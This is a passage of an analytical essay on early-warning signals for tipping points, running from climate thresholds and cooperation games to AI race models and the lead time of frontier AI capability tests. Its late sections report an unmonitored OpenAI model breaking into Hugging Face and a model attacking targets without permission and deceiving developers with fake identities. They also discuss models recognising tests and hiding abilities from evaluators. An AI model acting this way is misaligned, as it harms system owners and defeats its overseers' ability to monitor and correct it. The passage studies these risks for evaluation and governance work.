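The latest evidence gives some support to the signal. Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, looked for critical slowing down in 27 climate models' simulations of 1850 to 2014. None showed it in the sea-surface temperature index, although the observed index does. Boers infers that no physical process in the models, other than a change in the circulation, could have produced the observed signal, so the real circulation may be losing stability. The inference is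 reasonable for physical processes. But the simulated record has no gaps or changes of instrument, so the comparison doesn't rule out the main concern of Ben-Yami and colleagues, that such flaws in the observations could have produced the signal.

A planner deciding about emissions needs to know how much more often this signal appears when a collapse is near than when it isn't, rather than the date of the collapse. If the signal were twice as likely when a collapse is near, it would raise a 10 per cent chance of a nearby threshold to about 18 per cent, which could justify a good deal of extra caution. If it were equally likely in both cases, it shouldn't change the planner's estimate at all. The experts' worry about false alarms concerns this ratio, which nobody has been able to measure.

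### When one collapse sets off another

A trend may also stop being a guide because another system has tipped. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) model a slow "upstream" system that influences a faster "downstream" one. As long as the upstream system changes gradually, the pressure on the downstream system grows gradually, and the downstream trend can be extrapolated. When the upstream system tips, that pressure suddenly grows much faster.

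If the downstream system tips while the upstream system is still collapsing, any warning typically comes only on the timescale of that collapse. For example, if pressure builds for 500 years before an upstream collapse that takes 20, useful warning for the downstream system would come only years or decades ahead, even with centuries of measurements. The downstream system's earlier trend could have been accurate and still have pointed to a much later date. A planner who monitors each system separately may therefore be falsely reassured by the downstream one, and an alarm upstream is a reason for caution about both.

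### Deciding that a change has already happened

An early-warning signal concerns a threshold not yet crossed. If the catastrophe comes after a delay, a planner may also want to know whether a crossing has already changed the system. *Quickest detection* treats this as another optimal stopping problem. The planner watches a noisy series of measurements and "stops" by declaring that a change has occurred. Declaring too early risks a false alarm, while waiting for more evidence loses time.

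A standard solution is to keep a running score. The score rises when a reading fits the changed system better than the unchanged one, and falls when it fits worse, though never below zero. The planner declares a change when the score reaches a fixed level. If the planner knows what the measurements look like before and after the change, this rule minimises the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

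Suppose the planner takes monthly readings and the change shifts their average by one standard deviation. With a bar of 4, the rule detects the change after about 8 months and raises a false alarm about once in 28 years. Raising the bar to 5 lengthens the delay to about 10 months and reduces false alarms to about one in 78 years. The added delay is this short only because the change is large compared with the noise.

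Deopa and Rinaldo (2020), in *Quickest Detection of Ecological Regimes for Natural Resource Management*, apply the method to the Cantareira reservoirs, which supply São Paulo. The water level began to fall sharply in early 2013, and by July 2014 the operational capacity had run out. Deopa and Rinaldo calculate that their procedure could have detected the change more than six months before the water company altered its pumping. Pumping less from that point could have delayed the depletion substantially, or perhaps prevented it. The calculation has the benefit of hindsight, since they chose a case in which a crisis had occurred, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the company would have had to act on in ordinary dry years.

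In Deopa and Rinaldo's model, a profit-maximising monopolist who expects a harmful shift may extract more of the resource, whereas a government may extract less if society is risk-averse enough. An alarm addressed only to the firm could therefore speed up depletion.

### Whether there is time to react

Du Plessis and colleagues divide the response to an alarm into the time needed to decide and the time needed for the action to take effect. If the two together exceed the *lead time*, the time between the alarm and the crossing, the action can't prevent the crossing. For example, an alarm 15 years before the crossing comes too late to prevent it if governments need 5 years to agree and their measures need 20 more to work. If the system is slow and can tolerate a short overshoot, action soon after the crossing may still avert the collapse.

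A late alarm can still be useful for adaptation, such as moving people away from a coast, because adaptation only has to be ready before the harm arrives. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a measure with benefits and no drawbacks is worth taking whether or not a threshold is near, so it needs no alarm.

Lead time also depends on the planner's pace. The test in the running example looks 20 units ahead. At one unit a month, the threshold is at most 20 months away when a correct alarm sounds. If it takes 24 months to decide and then halt the advance, the planner will cross the threshold wherever it lies in those 20 units. At half that speed, the planner covers only 12 units in 24 months and stops in time if the threshold lies in the last 8 of the 20. So slowing down can reduce the risk of an advance even when each unit is equally dangerous at any speed, provided there is a signal worth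 waiting for.

If a planner can hold at the present level, a simpler remedy is to stop before each test and advance again only if the test raises no alarm. The level then stays fixed while the planner decides, so a slow committee delays the next advance but adds no step hazard. This isn't possible with the climate, because warming continues for a while after emissions fall. The alarm has to come early enough to allow for that warming too.

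## When several parties advance at the same time

Stopping before each test works for a planner who alone controls the level. If a rival can raise it too, the planner who stops is still exposed to whatever the rival does next.

Suppose two parties share the running example. Each starts with 40 and gains 1 for every unit it adds to their common level, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. At level 10, where a single planner would stop, each has 45. The next unit has a 1 in 90 chance of containing the threshold, so the party that takes it gains 1, while each party's expected loss is 0.5. If each chooses its best advance given the other's, they advance to level 40. More parties would advance further still.

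| Parties | Level where they stop | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 81 |
| 2 | 40 | 40% | 72 |
| 4 | 64 | 64% | 52 |
| 10 | 84 | 84% | 27 |

Staying at 0 would have been worth 80 in total, so even two rivals end up worse off than if neither had moved. Each correctly compares the gain with the hazard rate times the damage, but counts only the damage to itself.

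One party can't solve the problem by holding back on its own. If it stays at 0, the other's best advance rises from 20 units to 30, because the next step is safer when the total level is lower. The common level ends at 30 instead of 40, but the expected value of the party that held back falls from 36 to 28.

### Known and unknown thresholds

The economist Scott Barrett argued in a 2013 paper on climate treaties that fear of a threshold can restrain rivals if they know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) turned this argument into a laboratory game in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Ten players represent countries on course to cross a climate threshold. They avoid it only if they collectively buy enough poker chips, which stand for cuts in emissions. Each player can buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip returns €0.05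 to each player, whoever bought it. If the group buys too few, each player loses €15.

Suppose everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, and the other nine players have bought 15 each. Buying one €1 chip too few would save the tenth player €0.95 but lose them €15, so it pays to buy all 15. But if nobody else buys any, one player's 20 chips can't save the group, so it is best to buy none. This is a coordination game, in which either outcome is stable once the players expect it. They need only trust one another to reach the better one.

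If the number needed is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, the group as a whole should buy all 200 chips. The last one costs €1 and brings the ten players €2 in total, €0.50 in ordinary benefits and €1.50 in lower expected losses. But its buyer receives only a tenth of that, or €0.20, so each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, whatever the others do. The game has become a prisoners' dilemma, in which self-interest leads the players to an outcome they would all like to avoid.

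Full cooperation can sustain itself only when the range is less than 15.8 chips wide. Leaving out a chip saves a player €0.95 and costs, on average, €15 divided by the width of the range in chips. The two amounts are equal at a width of 15.8 chips.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) had already reported experiments in which a known threshold made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to collapse. This fits the theory, because a player who cares about average earnings needs to know only the average loss, whereas the width of the range of possible thresholds determines how much one contributed chip changes the chance of catastrophe.

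The 2014 experiment tested the dividing line. In it, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions. All versions had the same average threshold. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding, then chose once how many chips to buy.

| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
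|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe. In the last three versions, the most successful group reduced the probability of catastrophe by 7 per cent. Results worsened sharply between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The theory was less accurate about how much players would buy. It predicts that they will buy nothing beyond that point, but many still bought the cheap chips.

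### Warnings given to a group

If a narrower range restores cooperation, an early-warning signal that arrives in time might too. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a target, every member lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

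Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range by 70 per cent, to between $84 and $156. Others received one that narrowed it by 90 per cent, to between $108 and $132.

The 70 per cent reduction had no effect. The 90 per cent reduction raised total contributions to about the level of the groups that had known the target all along. Hurlstone, White and Newell recall in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026) that it also more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe. But each version had only ten groups, and the 2025 paper describes the increase in that chance as not reliable.

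In the 2026 experiment, the warning was worse news because it showed that the threshold was closer than groups had thought, as well as easier to locate. The experiment had 750 participants in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions. The groups that would receive a warning began with a target somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens. At half-time they learned that it now lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively compare the average targets of 100 and 150 tokens to the 2°C and 1.5°C climate targets.

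| Version | Groups reaching 100 tokens | Groups reaching 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target known to be 100 | 100% | not compared |
| Target between 50 and 150, no warning | 80% | not compared |
| Target known to be 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| Target between 100 and 200, no warning | nearly all | 28% |
| Warning that the target is now 135 to 165 | 96% | 28% |
| Warning that the target is now 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

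The paper's text gives 90 per cent where the table has 96. But 25 groups can't produce a figure of 90 per cent, and the reported significance test fits 24 successes out of 25, which is 96 per cent.

At 100 tokens, the improvement from 80 to 100 per cent after the more precise warning is borderline statistically significant. Reaching 100 tokens wouldn't have saved any group, though, because by then the target was at least 145. At 150 tokens, neither warning led to a success rate significantly above the 28 per cent achieved by groups that had faced the higher uncertain target from the start.

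Part of the difficulty was that groups had little time to catch up. A group on course for 100 tokens had paid in about 50 halfway through. Its five players could add at most 100 in the remaining five rounds, so they could reach 150 only if everyone paid the maximum every round. The cost was also a difficulty, since even groups that knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens, three-quarters of their money, failed more than a third of the time.

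These games are good evidence about how people respond when one feature of a problem changes and the rest stays the same, but they can't show how often states or firms would cooperate. The players are anonymous equals who stake small sums on a single game, and the experimenter tells them the possible thresholds and the exact loss. States and firms have unequal costs and argue about whether the threshold exists. Unlike these players, they can also punish one another, and for that reason the games may underestimate cooperation.

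The dividing line depends on the stakes, so a 10 per cent range is not a general requirement. If each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to 158, and full cooperation could sustain itself in all five versions. For a real threshold, the width of the range matters relative to the loss each party would suffer and the saving from holding back less.

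### When an unknown threshold supports restraint

*Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, several players share a resource that refills completely each period, such as a freshwater reservoir. If their combined use in any period exceeds an unknown threshold, the resource permanently loses some or all of its productivity. The players know that their present use is safe.

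The players learn nothing from a safe increase except that the new level is safe, and overshooting the threshold by a lot is no worse than overshooting by a little, so they gain nothing from splitting an increase into several steps. If they explore at all, they do it in the first period and then stay at the level they reached. They also risk less when the level they already know to be safe is higher.

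If present use is valuable enough, each player prefers to leave it unchanged as long as the others do, which is also best for the group. If it is less valuable, the players may together increase use once, by more than is best for the group. If that increase doesn't cross the threshold, no player wants to go further, and doing so wouldn't be best for the group either.

The rivals in the running example behave in much the same way. They advance from 0 to 40, which is too far, but if they get there unharmed, they both hold without any agreement. Two rivals who started at 40 with equal shares would never move. A single planner would hold at any safe level from 10 upwards, so private and common interest conflict only at levels below 40.

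Diekert attributes the difference from Barrett's result to time, because Barrett's players choose only once and so can't learn that a level is safe and then rely on it. The models also differ in that Barrett's players cross the threshold unless they pay to avoid it, while Diekert's are safe unless they push further. Climate change is closer to Barrett's model, since ordinary economic activity keeps raising greenhouse gas levels. AI development would be closer to Diekert's if existing AI systems were known to be safe to keep running and if crossing the threshold were immediately apparent.

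Even then, cooperation isn't assured. Diekert's model also has an "aggressive" equilibrium in which everyone expects the others to use up the resource at once. Restraint then saves nothing, so everyone joins in. In a worked example, caution remains the better choice unless a player thinks the others are very likely to be aggressive. But Diekert cites an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to coordinate on the cautious outcome, and suggests they may have been unable to communicate.

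### Does shared ruin deter an AI race?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. The answers fit both a coordination game and a prisoners' dilemma, since players in either would like everyone to stop, so they don't show whether a firm would pause once its rivals had.

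Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to restrain a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Two rivals can each deploy first. With probability p the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise both suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

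leader: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

follower: −(1 − p) × D

A rival faces the same expected loss from ruin whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is one half, the loss from ruin is 200 and deployment costs 10. The leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so both rivals want to lead, although both would do better if nobody deployed and each got zero. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, the leader expects −960 and the follower −1,000, so leading is still better by 40.

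Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20, where leading becomes better than following, to 220, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, the region extends to 2,020. A larger loss therefore makes racing irrational for the participants as a group over a wider range of prizes, without giving either of them a reason to stop.

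The cancellation occurs only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that a party that holds back expects its rival to deploy with probability q. When ruin costs 200, holding back is worth −100 × q, so deploying is better only if q is above 60 per cent. When ruin costs 2,000, q must be above 96 per cent. If there is some chance that the rival will also hold back, then, a larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent.

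Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players can still choose whether to start. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from ruin exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects more broadly to treating the race as a prisoners' dilemma, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, q depends partly on what each party does, and a party that treats q as fixed at 100 per cent may help raise it to that level.

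The risk must also be the same whichever party leads. In Tan's own model, p rises with the time spent on safety research. If ruin has a payoff of −2,000 and a rival some months behind would deploy when p reached 0.6, the follower's payoff would be −800 instead of −1,000. That is better than the leader's −960, so a party with a lead should wait.

The opposite happens if each party thinks it is safer than its rival, though at most one of them can be right. A party that puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.1 × D. This "saviour premium", as Tan calls it, grows with the danger, so the parties most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

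### Why firms may race for something with negative value

In Tan's model, a rival chooses only when to deploy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms up to a critical market size. Beyond that size, the firms still race even though the expected payoff is negative.

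Dziuda's explanation, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Like Tan's comparison, this relies on the other firms carrying on. But here a firm's own caution does lower the total risk, which probably helps explain why the number of firms matters, since one firm among three can change the total much more than one among thirty.

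The model also complicates the case for limiting computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer because firms can also spend more on safety.

Competition can even delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may rush to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait for a rival to try the technology and reveal whether it is safe. Waiting is useful in this model because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period without further harm. If the first failure were irreversible, the waiting firm would learn of it too late.

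### What rivals can see of each other

*Racing to Ruin* is the closest of these models to the single planner's problem because the disaster behaves like an unknown threshold and a firm that stops adds no further risk. Only the more advanced firm's level can trigger the disaster.

Suppose two firms each start with 80, gain 2 for each unit of their own level and lose 1 for each unit of their rival's. If they advance together to level Q, each has 80 + Q, and both would prefer to stop at 10. But at 10, a firm that continues alone gains 2 from the next unit, against an expected loss of 1. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh's theorems imply a final level between 30 and 40. At 40, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival's expected loss from another unit would equal its gain.

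So competition pushes the firms too far, but only up to a limit. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, however, a firm that stops falls behind until its rival responds, and there may be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other would never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

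Faster monitoring doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can make each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns if monitoring becomes fast enough.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate hazards, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and at high hazards, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Contrary to Tan's result, more danger brings more restraint, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to respond. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain,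 because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

### Commitments that change the outcome

A promise is weak if it doesn't change incentives. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, nearly everyone kept their pledge when doing so was in their interest, but fewer than one in five did when the range of possible thresholds was widest. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't limit speed or set penalties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the accord's audits could lower risk but that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

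Economists disagree about how much one firm can achieve by committing to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and in the two-party version of the running example, the rival advances further. The response depends on why the rival is advancing. A rival that hurries for fear of losing can relax when the other slows down, while one that wants the benefits of a higher level will use the other's restraint to advance further.

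A limit that binds everyone has a much larger effect in Gan's model. In the scenario behind the learn-then-replay policy, a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research stretches the period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety cuts it only to 53.6 per cent. Gan sets the strength of competition to reproduce the scenario's racing speed, so the comparison shows the effect a common limit would have if the scenario were right, but doesn't test the scenario itself.

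Sharing the prize weakens the motive to be first. In Tan's example with ruin at 200, promising the follower about 48 per cent of the prize would remove the suicide region, and an equal split would leave no reason to deploy first, however large the prize. But the follower has to believe that the winner will share the prize, and a winner with a decisive advantage might be hard to hold to that promise.

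Tan also proposes that a developer post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader can lose the deposit, it doesn't cancel out of the comparison. Eliminating the region would require a deposit twice as large as one party's loss from ruin, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

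Both schemes need inspectors who can tell what each party is doing. Verification can calm a race while everyone is known to be far from deployment, but Tan warns that it may set off a sprint near the end, when a trailing party learns that its rival is about to win. Tan would therefore combine verification with a shared prize.

Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals who haven't agreed to anything.

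Enforcement from outside can work too. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions. Such penalties give a country a reason to hold back even if the threshold is too uncertain to deter it.

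## How well frontier AI tests warn of dangerous capability

Someone has to notice that a model is getting close to danger before a developer can hold back, whether by choice or because a regulator requires it. AI companies mainly rely on tests of what their models can do to detect this. These tests serve as alarms, so their value depends on their miss rate, false-alarm rate and lead time.

### The companies' rules

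A typical rule sets an alert level somewhat below a capability threshold. In Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and since revised, the alert was meant to go off when a model might reach the threshold before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as extra computation) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If the alert went off, the company had to draw up a response plan.

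OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

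After the first warning, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also made a new monitoring system compulsory when training its most capable models. The system checks the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It uses about 20 per cent more computing power. Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI had released Astra by late September. The company is now rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI builds.

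Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It relies heavily on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and sometimes submits to outside review. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but says that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

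The thresholds also change. Anthropic lists three versions of the policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons. Revisions may well improve the thresholds, but they make it hard to build up a record of hits and misses under any one definition.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed in advance. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and left unclear who would decide.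 The scores cover written policies rather than companies' actions, and they predate the 2026 revisions.

Vague wording shortens the lead time. If a company decides what an alarm means only after it sounds, it spends time meant for pausing on arguing about whether to pause. California law may encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and vague promises are harder to violate.

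### How far a model can move between tests

The best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on the mostly software-based tasks used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months.

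A company that tests every six months could find a model just below the alert level and, at the next test, its successor at three times that level. To catch the successor before it reaches the danger level, the company has to set the alert level at less than a third of the danger level.

It also needs time to run the test and respond. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a single evaluation at one to two weeks or more, because it involves about a thousand runs and people have to check suspicious ones for cheating. The table assumes that a company regards a horizon of 100 hours as dangerous, and the last column allows six weeks to evaluate the model, decide and act.

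| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe alert level | With six weeks to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82 hours | 62 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56 hours | 42 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 10 hours | 7 hours |

The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If this company tested every six months and needed six weeks to respond, its alarm would already have gone off. With monthly tests, it could wait until that figure had more than doubled.

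The table assumes steady growth, but capability jumps when new models are released. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for the first to 12 for the second, a 2.4-fold increase, compared with 1.6-fold on the current trend. Six months at that pace would bring an eightfold rise. Some of the jump may be measurement error, since the 95 per cent interval for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

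An interval that wide is much larger than a threefold margin. A cautious company could raise the alarm as soon as the top of the interval reached the alert level, much as a safe explorer relies on the lowest plausible margin. With an alert level of 31 hours, the second model would have triggered the alarm even though its estimate was 12 hours.

The growth rate of time horizons is more dependable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis of its earlier results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over six months at between 2.9 and 3.6 times. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another,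 would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That error would largely cancel out if the company also set its 100-hour danger level on METR's scale, but not if it derived the figure from the length of a real project.

Scores on other tests can rise even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of reasoning puzzles in which the player must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. That is an average rise of nearly 9 percentage points a month, equivalent to about 52 points in six months.

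These puzzles aren't dangerous, but a test of a dangerous ability could show the same pattern. If the alert level were 10 per cent and the danger level 50 per cent, a model family's score could pass both between two tests six months apart. A score near zero is also poor evidence of how far a model is from the danger level, because a model that can almost do the tasks and one that is nowhere near can both score zero. Easier versions of the same tasks would help to tell them apart.

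### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A test that the best models nearly always pass can't measure how much better the next ones are. METR had this problem in January 2026, when its newly enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models failed, as METR (2026) acknowledged. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but these are slow and expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, and doubling the length of the tasks would double the hours.

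Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A threefold margin can therefore cover much less progress on one part of the scale than on another.

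Whether long horizons on tests carry over to real work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated on METR's scale from other benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Results from METR's new open-ended tasks also suggest a gap between tests and real work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

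If a catastrophe would require long, messy projects that demand good judgement, an alarm based on software tasks may sound too early. This objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked, and models improve quickly with the help of success that a computer can check. OpenAI's first Critical rating for a model was also in cybersecurity.

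The ability to speed up AI research lies somewhere in between. Anthropic's threshold for this ability is AI help that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said it didn't consider the threshold met by its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "though this assessment is uncertain".

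The two statements are consistent, and the forecast gives more lead time than waiting for a test result would. But a forecast is harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined the same question with unusual access to the company. The evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an evaluator who had seen everything couldn't be sure whether the warning was correct.

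### Abilities that the tests don't bring out

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to elicit it. The tools testers provide can make a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. If a company's alert level had been 80 per cent, only the second result would have triggered it. Retesting an old model with better tools can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, but only after the model has been in use.

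OpenAI has already had a serious failure of a related kind. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. When a company uses its estimate of a model's ability to decide how closely to monitor it, one mistake can undermine both the estimate and the monitoring.

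A model may also recognise a test and not behave as it would in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the first released version of Astra, in simulated software projects. The model attacked targets without permission at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and it created fake identities to deceive developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, said that the model's reasoning about whether it was in a simulation was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had stated were real, which counts against dismissing the attacks as a false alarm from a model that was only playing along.

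The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. Suppose a test misses every dangerous model that hides its abilities in this way and 20 per cent of those that don't. If 30 per cent of dangerous models hide their abilities, the test misses 44 per cent overall. In the running example, the planner could fully trust a test that gives no warning only up to a miss rate of about 51 per cent, which this test would reach if 39 per cent of dangerous models hid their abilities. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, since a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

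In its August risk assessment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it lists this problem among the assessment's limitations. It acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would also weaken the company's argument that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the present ones.

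### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Even a perfect test of a finished model comes too late if the dangerous ability appeared halfway through training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear in very small language models. The ability was *induction*, which means predicting that one item will follow another because it did so earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that a component that uses information from the preceding item usually forms first. Howe's method gave a warning when this component reached a fixed strength.

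Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values. Induction appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. The alarm typically went off 975 steps earlier, about 15 per cent of the run, and in almost exactly the order in which the models later gained the ability. The training loss, the error score that developers routinely watch, predicted the order equally well but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

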